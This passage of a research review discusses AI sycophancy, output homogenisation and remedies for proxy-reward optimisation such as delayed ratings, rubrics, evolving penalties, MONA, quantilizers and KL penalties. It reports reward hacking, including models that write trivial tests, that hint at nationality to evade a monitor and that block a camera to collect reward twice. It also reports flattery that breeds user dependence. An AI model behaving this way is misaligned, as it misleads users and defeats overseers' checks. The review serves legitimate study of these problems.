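Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it little or only for information and criticism, while 27 had it write much of the text. Essays by the heavy users were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people without access, and were much more similar to one another in meaning.

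The participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The light users' essays resembled the control group's, which could mean that light use is harmless or that people with more to say used the model less. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 people would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure compares only the heavy users with the control group. The figure also describes what the essays argued, and the writers' own opinions may not have changed.

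Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the control group. A company using satisfaction as its proxy would not have noticed the loss of creativity and voice.

A second experiment removed this choice. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and feedback to three models. The students made small revisions that changed the essays in different ways, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of essay that no student had written. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready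 once it could introduce them efficiently and benefit from them.

Some of this shared shift is probably stylistic. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives, and a measure of meaning may also pick up such changes. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less diverse, which moving every essay in the same direction would not by itself cause.

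The researchers also found changes in professional writing. A detection tool classed 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as generated by language models. Across about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one generated review, the generated reviews scored papers a point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments on co-writing. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from a model produced stories that evaluators considered more creative individually, but that were more similar to one another. Ratings of single stories could not reveal this loss of variety. Padmakumar and He found that co-writing with a model trained on human feedback made different authors' content more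 alike, which they attributed to the text the model contributed.

### How alike are the models?

Help from a model makes people's writing more alike only if the model gives different people similar text. If people use different models, those models also have to resemble one another. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, usually eight times per category. The models named "oak" as their example of a tree 95% of the time, while 31% of American students in an older survey gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

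The comparison is approximate, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. The result was reversed in one category, countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France and others.

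Parikh matched words exactly because researchers dispute some of the earlier evidence. Many studies convert answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and count two answers as similar if their numbers are close. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Parikh describes, re-examined one such study and found that it had counted 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers as similar. Some of the original effect remained after they corrected for this.

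Nakayashiki and Watanabe object that the usual comparisons between people and models rely on participants who follow a researcher's instructions, and who may therefore agree more than people normally do. They used passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model selected 14. Two readers had about 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models all tend to select sentences from certain positions in a document. The two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than position and sentence length would predict, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

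Those two models are an unusually similar pair. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did. All the models received the same instruction, while the readers highlighted for different reasons, which may explain part of the gap.

### Private advice that takes the user's side

Evidence that AI systems harden people's views comes mainly from conversations in which people ask for advice or discuss politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

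The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
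|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversations, the differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people it came from an AI system changed the effect significantly. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

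Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the model for similar questions. The paper's title refers to "dependence", but the evidence for it is what participants said they intended to do after one interaction. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, and concludes that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships.

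Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference in the live conversations could therefore mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three political experiments with 3,285 people, which did include a control group. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and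 healthcare.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a validating chatbot. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so asking users about bias would have been misleading.

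The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. An assistant that stopped validating people but still selected facts to suit them might therefore be less enjoyable without being less polarising.

### When sycophantic advice brings people closer

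Those results come mostly from chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore compared talking to an ordinary model with having no conversation. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI model first.

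The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But conversations with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it significantly compared with no conversation.

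Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something even from slanted advice and can allow for a slant they expect. Suppose someone leaning towards a risky investment hears five arguments for it and three against. If they had already thought of most of the arguments for it but none of those against, the conversation should make them more cautious. But the study found no evidence that opposing arguments mattered more because they were new. Choices converged more when the model supplied more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments.

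This convergence is not necessarily harmful. On decisions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the differences that disappeared were mistakes. On questions of taste or values, a smaller gap could mean that people understood the choice better or that they gave up a preference of their own.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval but did not measure what people would have thought without advice. The situations also differ, because someone who has quarrelled with a friend has more reason to want to be right than someone choosing between investments, and may be less willing to discount advice that agrees with them.

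### The majority takes everything

Training on average approval could cause flattening even if every rater answers honestly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y. If a model gives X with probability p, the share of raters who get their preferred answer is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

If 60% of raters prefer answer X and 40% prefer Y, a model that maximises average approval always gives X and satisfies 60% of raters. A model that matched the raters would give Y 40% of the time, but it would satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them on average. A developer who tracked only average approval would see the more varied model as eight points worse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the same argument for a 51% majority, and proposes matching the raters on questions that depend on personal opinion.

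The mechanism can also favour neutral answers. If 70% of people on each side would give a neutral answer a thumbs-up, but an answer that takes a side would get one only from the 60% of people who agree with it, the maximiser gives everybody the neutral answer.

In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its base policy, a remedy discussed later. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that a weak penalty still exaggerates the majority. If a share s of raters prefers an answer, the best policy gives that answer with probability proportional to

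base probability × s^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, a base policy that gives X and Y equally often ends up matching the raters at 60% and 40%. At β = 0.1, each share is raised to the tenth power, and the model gives X 98% of the time. Even a base policy that gives Y nine times out of ten ends up giving X about 86% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty only works against it.

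### Uniform answers before preference training

These calculations show that preference training can remove variety, but much of the uniformity seems to come from earlier stages. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) attribute it to the training data and next-word prediction as well as preference training.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from four models after each stage of further training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so.

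To find out whether fine-tuning had created the similarity, the researchers tested models that had only been pre-trained. When asked to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The preference for one metaphor therefore existed before fine-tuning, and text that sounded like an assistant was enough to trigger it.

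They also fine-tuned the same model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt this metaphor, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. Their own results qualify this, because the model did learn the unusual metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times. The experiments covered metaphors on only five topics.

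Parikh's results are consistent with this. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers across the 105 models and checked how pre-trained models ranked them. The pre-trained models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance. But they gave that answer far less often when they had to produce one themselves. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 58% after preference training. The first increase was partly due to the model learning to answer questions at all.

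Copying the most frequent words does not explain these preferences. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the models' favourite was the answer with the highest word frequency of all those they gave. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

The training data also affects when variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety of meaning in three versions of OLMo 3 7B across 15 tasks. The numbers are percentage changes from the pre-trained model.

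| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained to imitate reasoning written by only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less variety at first. Preference training then removed much more variety from the Instruct version, which still had more of it. As with sycophancy, fine-tuning on examples written by other models may also pass on the effects of those models' own preference training.

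The RL-Zero version kept nearly all its variety although it was trained to maximise a reward. But its rewards mostly concerned mathematics, programming and following instructions, so this is weak evidence about training a model to maximise approval. It had no specific reward for creative writing. There it kept about 100% of the original variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the pre-trained model's only half the time.

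Losing variety is an improvement when the variety came from errors. Karouzos and colleagues separated this kind of loss from the loss of variety among correct answers. Loss among correct answers made up only 38% of the total in one programming test, but 83% in a test of following instructions.

Other studies give preference training a larger role. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites seven studies that identify training after pre-training as the main cause of uniform output, though this includes supervised fine-tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from a model based on Mistral 7B. The share of questions on which all ten answers were alike rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 4.0% after preference training. The average number of distinct answers fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28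 to 8.63 and then 8.01. Preference training reduced variety in this test, but most of the answers still differed.

### Does the pursuit of approval cause hardening?

In the 60/40 example, the model gives everyone the majority's preferred answer because it can't distinguish between the raters. If it can identify which answer each user prefers, it can give X to one group and Y to the other, and approval rises from 60% to 100%. Maximising approval can therefore produce uniform answers when a model has little information about its users, and answers that confirm each user's opinion when it has more.

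Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably already happened, because developers optimise models for immediate satisfaction and people prefer the model that takes their side. The experiments on how sycophancy arises in training support part of this argument, though they also showed other causes. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point, and ordinary assistants may already have reached it. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no increase in sycophancy over time.

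## Is it enough to choose a better signal?

The maximiser in the five-reply example flatters everyone because flattery gets the most thumbs-up ratings. The most direct remedy is to keep maximising but replace the thumbs-up rate with a score closer to true value. Candidates include surveys, ratings users give weeks later, return visits, written criteria that a second model applies, and combinations of these.

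### Letting people set the priorities

Most surveys ask about one post at a time, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) instead asked people to decide what a whole feed should look like.

Their 20 participants were Americans aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to posts from reliable sources, but had not engaged more with such posts. In an interview, each participant then designed a feed for a fictional user, naming the values it should serve and ranking posts from a set of 15.

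The resulting feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and participants found them more satisfying than feeds ranked by engagement. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked feeds, whereas the survey-based Twitter feeds had shown fewer posts from readers' political opponents.

That difference may come from the task. Designing a feed for somebody else encourages people to think about what a good feed should contain, and the researchers deliberately included posts from both sides. They also left out four people whose clicks and coins did not conflict. Nobody had to use the feeds afterwards, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading them or benefit from them.

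### Waiting before asking

Suppose the assistant's developer asks users to rate its career advice again after a month, when those who quit their jobs have begun to see how their businesses are doing. The later ratings below are invented, like the other numbers in the example.

| Reply | Thumbs-up rate, r | Positive ratings a month later | True value, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank advice | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
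| B: evasive answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C: warm, with warnings | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D: mild flattery | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| E: extravagant flattery | 0.95 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

Both ratings average about 0.52 under the base policy, so a developer comparing averages would see no reason to prefer either. But a maximiser of the later rating always gives frank advice, which has a true value of 0.80, instead of extravagant flattery. The later rating doesn't have to match v exactly to be useful to a maximiser, as long as it ranks a good reply highest.

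In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that waiting helps because people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, which the adviser can influence. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the researchers simulated them. After a chatbot gave shopping advice, a language model simulated the customer's decision and whether the product met their needs. A simulated customer then rated the advice. Since the chatbot's claims could not change what the product was really like, exaggerating no longer improved its rating.

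The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who had to choose products without seeing all their features.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so they would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading its customers. But shopping is an easy case for the method, because the researchers could tell people at once whether a television had the resolution they needed. Someone who resigns with a weak business plan may still not know a month later that it is weak. The theory behind the method also treats the user's underlying preferences as fixed, so it doesn't cover an adviser that changes them.

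### When the system can influence the later rating

Suppose a month of mild flattery makes a share k of users dependent on the assistant, and that 95% of dependent users rate its advice positively, however their business is doing. The later rating of reply D becomes

0.35(1 − k) + 0.95k = 0.35 + 0.60k

This exceeds the 0.75 for frank advice once k is above two-thirds. The maximiser then goes back to flattery, and true value falls from 0.80 to 0.20, or lower if the dependence is itself harmful. Even if susceptible users are a minority, an assistant that can recognise them can flatter them and advise everyone else frankly, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

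*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how ratings and attachment change over four weeks. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions "relationship-seeking" (warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings) and others more formal and distant.

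In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, so using a later rating would have corrected much of the initial error. But people who used these versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The month of conversations did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health.

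Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may partly reflect the end of the study. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, so mild flattery is a more plausible route to dependence than extravagant flattery. The wording of the question also mattered. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so a developer who asked about helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer them.

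Dependence can distort *retention*, meaning whether people come back, particularly easily. Platforms value retention because, as *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) notes, sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. But people may also return because they depend on the model or, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest, because it takes their side.

Retention is also hard to train on directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) starts from an ideal reward of 1 if the user returns within a set period, then replaces it with predictions of whether the user will open an item and what they will do next. In practice, the system still maximises predicted engagement, but over a longer stretch of behaviour.

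### Written criteria and a model judge

A developer can also write down what a good reply should contain. In *rubric-based* training, each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. A criterion such as "names two risks of the business plan" would favour frank advice whether or not the user enjoys it.

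But a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and used three stronger models to check the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, among criteria it had only just begun to credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. The judge often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the reply had only implied. On a separate medical test, the model's score rose and then fell by a quarter of its gain.

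With a better judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and the medical test score kept rising. But a better judge could not make up for what the criteria left out. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the criteria, but preferred the original when asked about overall quality. Training had made replies more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward a reply for including something, and a model can meet more of those by making more claims.

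The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger judges. They had the model write replies with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same replies without them. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training judge's own score kept rising to the end or almost to the end, so it was no help in deciding when to stop.

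Other researchers change the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training begins. Random omission can't add a consideration that is missing from the list. If the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues' information bound hold, a fixed list would have to be extremely long to be safe for a near-perfect maximiser to optimise.

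### Combining signals and adding penalties

Using several signals can prevent a maximiser from exploiting the weakness of any one of them. Suppose the developer gives the thumbs-up rate a weight of w and the later rating a weight of 1 − w. The maximiser gives frank advice if w is below one-third, the warm reply with warnings if w is between one-third and about 0.71, and extravagant flattery if w is higher.

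A constraint is less sensitive to the exact number. If the assistant must choose the reply with the most thumbs-up ratings among those with a later rating of at least 0.5, it gives the warm reply, which has a true value of 0.70. Any minimum above 0.35 and up to 0.70 gives the same result. But it takes less dependence to defeat this constraint than to defeat the later rating on its own, because mild flattery only has to reach 0.5 instead of overtaking frank advice. It reaches 0.5 when a quarter of users have become dependent.

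Both methods require the developer to know in advance what might go wrong. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize that adds penalties as problems appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the assistant's recent replies and looks for habits that the reward model seems to be encouraging. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a second model checks every reply against that list:

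training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it any longer. The researchers tested the method on mental health counselling and creative writing, and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
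| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither word does much harm in a single reply, so a judge who sees one reply at a time may miss the repetition.

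The benchmark scores also come from a language model, and for counselling the same model generated the penalties. This could have favoured Dynalize, but its advantage was similar when a different model, Kimi K3, was the judge. Scores still fell slightly from their peak, so the penalties reduced overoptimisation but did not fully prevent it.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by supplementing its original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the habits they had found. When they trained a new assistant on the revised reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the new assistant's habits were different from those found before. This suggests that correcting known errors once is not enough, because further training can exploit others. But Dynalize can penalise only what a model detects in the replies it reads. It could detect a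 repeated opening word much more easily than a user's growing dependence, which might not be visible in any single conversation.

### The cost of penalising agreement

A penalty is also a proxy, and it can discourage good behaviour that resembles bad behaviour. An assistant should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but change a wrong one when the user supplies good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for both behaviours in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer.

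The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 8B 32.9 percentage points less likely to give up a correct answer, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one after seeing the evidence. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have missed the second effect and considered the training a success.

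The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about lesser-known people and works, the same training reduced unjustified changes by 41.9 points and increased justified ones by 9.6. Training for both goals together helped, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that many internal components drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

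### Who would define well-being?

Developers could also try to optimise directly for users' well-being. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of individual replies would not reflect that harm.

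They propose asking volunteers days or weeks later about regret and progress towards their goals, alongside established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Such answers would be scarce, so they also suggest training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, or scoring individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being. These substitutes are also proxies, and a system that maximises them could exploit their errors.

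Critics might object that this invites paternalism, since somebody has to decide what is good for the user. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels could still steer people.

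Even if users consent to the mode, someone must still decide what it should aim for. Someone who quits a job and fails in business may be less satisfied with life but glad to have tried, so whether encouragement counts as good advice could depend on the questionnaire. If the company chooses the questionnaire and the follow-up date, it still largely defines well-being. The people who would gain most from being challenged may also not choose the mode, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the questioning chatbots as biased.

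### Rewarding one step at a time

Another remedy changes how far ahead the reward looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards, which is why the recommender in the earlier example could gain by steering a user's tastes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action on

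reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful the step is likely to be in the long run. A system can therefore still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is worthwhile. In the recommender example, steering initially gets 0.2 fewer clicks than serving the user's present tastes, so training reinforces steering only if the overseer's approval of it is more than 0.2 higher.

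Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to allow cheating over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on hidden tests.

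In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision and used a monitor to penalise any mention of it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

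The third was a simple game in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA, which completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. That version of MONA used a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with learned models, the best version still never cheated, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, which may explain the low figure. Because the agent rarely completed the task, this result is little evidence of whether a more capable agent would cheat.

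Even with a good overseer, MONA prevents a system from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

The overseer's approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed second model made from the rewritten loan application, the hidden hints about nationality returned. A rating given a month later therefore can't serve as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to judge predicted outcomes because a system can manipulate the actual ones. Liang and colleagues recommend the opposite, because an adviser can distort people's predictions.

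For the five replies, Liang and colleagues have the better argument. Flattery takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy of this kind. If the reward is the thumbs-up rate, extravagant flattery leads frank advice by 0.95 to 0.60, so the overseer would have to rate frank advice more than 0.35 above flattery for frank advice to win. An overseer who enjoys flattery as much as the users do would increase flattery's lead. MONA would remove the incentive to flatter people now *in order to* make them dependent later, but each flattering reply would still earn its own thumbs-up, and they could become dependent anyway.

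## Does it help to keep a system close to trusted behaviour?

A developer who can't find a score that is safe to maximise can use a flawed one and limit how hard the system pursues it. Two methods do this by keeping the system close to a base policy that people already trust. A *quantilizer* chooses at random from the higher-scoring actions the base policy might take. *KL-regularised training*, widely used for chat assistants, subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward as the system moves away from the base policy.

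### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in the same proportions as the base policy. At q = 1 it follows the base policy. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser of the proxy reward, though only over actions the base policy might take.

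Suppose q = 0.6 for the five replies to the user with the weak business plan. The four replies with the highest thumbs-up rates, E, D, C and A, have a combined probability of exactly 0.6, so the quantilizer drops the evasive answer and divides the other probabilities by 0.6. It then gives frank advice 50% of the time, the warm reply 33%, mild flattery 15% and extravagant flattery 1.7%. If including all of the last reply's probability would take the total past q, the quantilizer includes only enough of it to reach q.

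| q | Share of extravagant flattery | Average r | Average v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.522 | 0.468 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.669 | 0.647 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.738 | 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.815 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.950 | −1.000 |

Here, any q above about 0.27 and below 1 beats the base policy. A developer who sees only r would not know this, because r keeps rising as q falls.

Taylor's guarantee limits the harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which is zero or more, and let P(a) and Q(a) be its probabilities under the base policy and the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides by q the probability of the actions it keeps and drops the rest, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives

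Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base policy. If extravagant flattery is the only harmful reply and its harm is 1, expected harm is 0.01 under the base policy, 0.017 at q = 0.6 and 0.1 at q = 0.1. These figures equal the limit because the harmful reply is entirely inside the top fraction.

No policy with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy reward r than the quantilizer. A policy that multiplies some action's probability by more than 1/q violates the guarantee if that action is the only harmful one. Among the policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest average r because it multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by 1/q until the total reaches 1.

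In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the guarantee to choose q, dividing the base policy's expected error by the largest expected error the developer will accept. If the base policy does 0.01 of harm on average and the developer will accept 0.02, q should be 0.5, which gives an average v of 0.616. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. They also warn that a developer can keep adjusting q to get apparently better performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, for example, lowering q from 0.3 to 0.1 raises r by 0.08 but loses most of the true value.

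### A charge for distance

In KL-regularised training, the developer chooses a number b and trains the policy π to maximise

average r − b × KL(π‖P), where KL(π‖P) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/P(a))

The best policy, π\*, gives each action a probability proportional to

P(a) × exp(r(a)/b)

If Z is the number we divide by to make these probabilities add up to one, then r(a) equals b × log(π\*(a)/P(a)) + b × log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives b × log Z − b × KL(π‖π\*). The first term is fixed, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and lowers the objective otherwise.

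A large b keeps the policy near the base, and a small b lets it approach a maximiser. Developers often adjust b during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note. The same five replies give these results:

| b | Share of extravagant flattery | Average r | Average v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.592 | 0.503 |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 0.632 | 0.501 |
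| 0.1 | 17.8% | 0.760 | 0.229 |
| 0.05 | 62.1% | 0.881 | −0.493 |

Average v never rises above about 0.505 for any b. The formula changes probabilities smoothly, so at b = 0.3 the assistant still gives the evasive answer 16% of the time but already gives extravagant flattery more than three times as often as before.

### Equal distance, unequal risk

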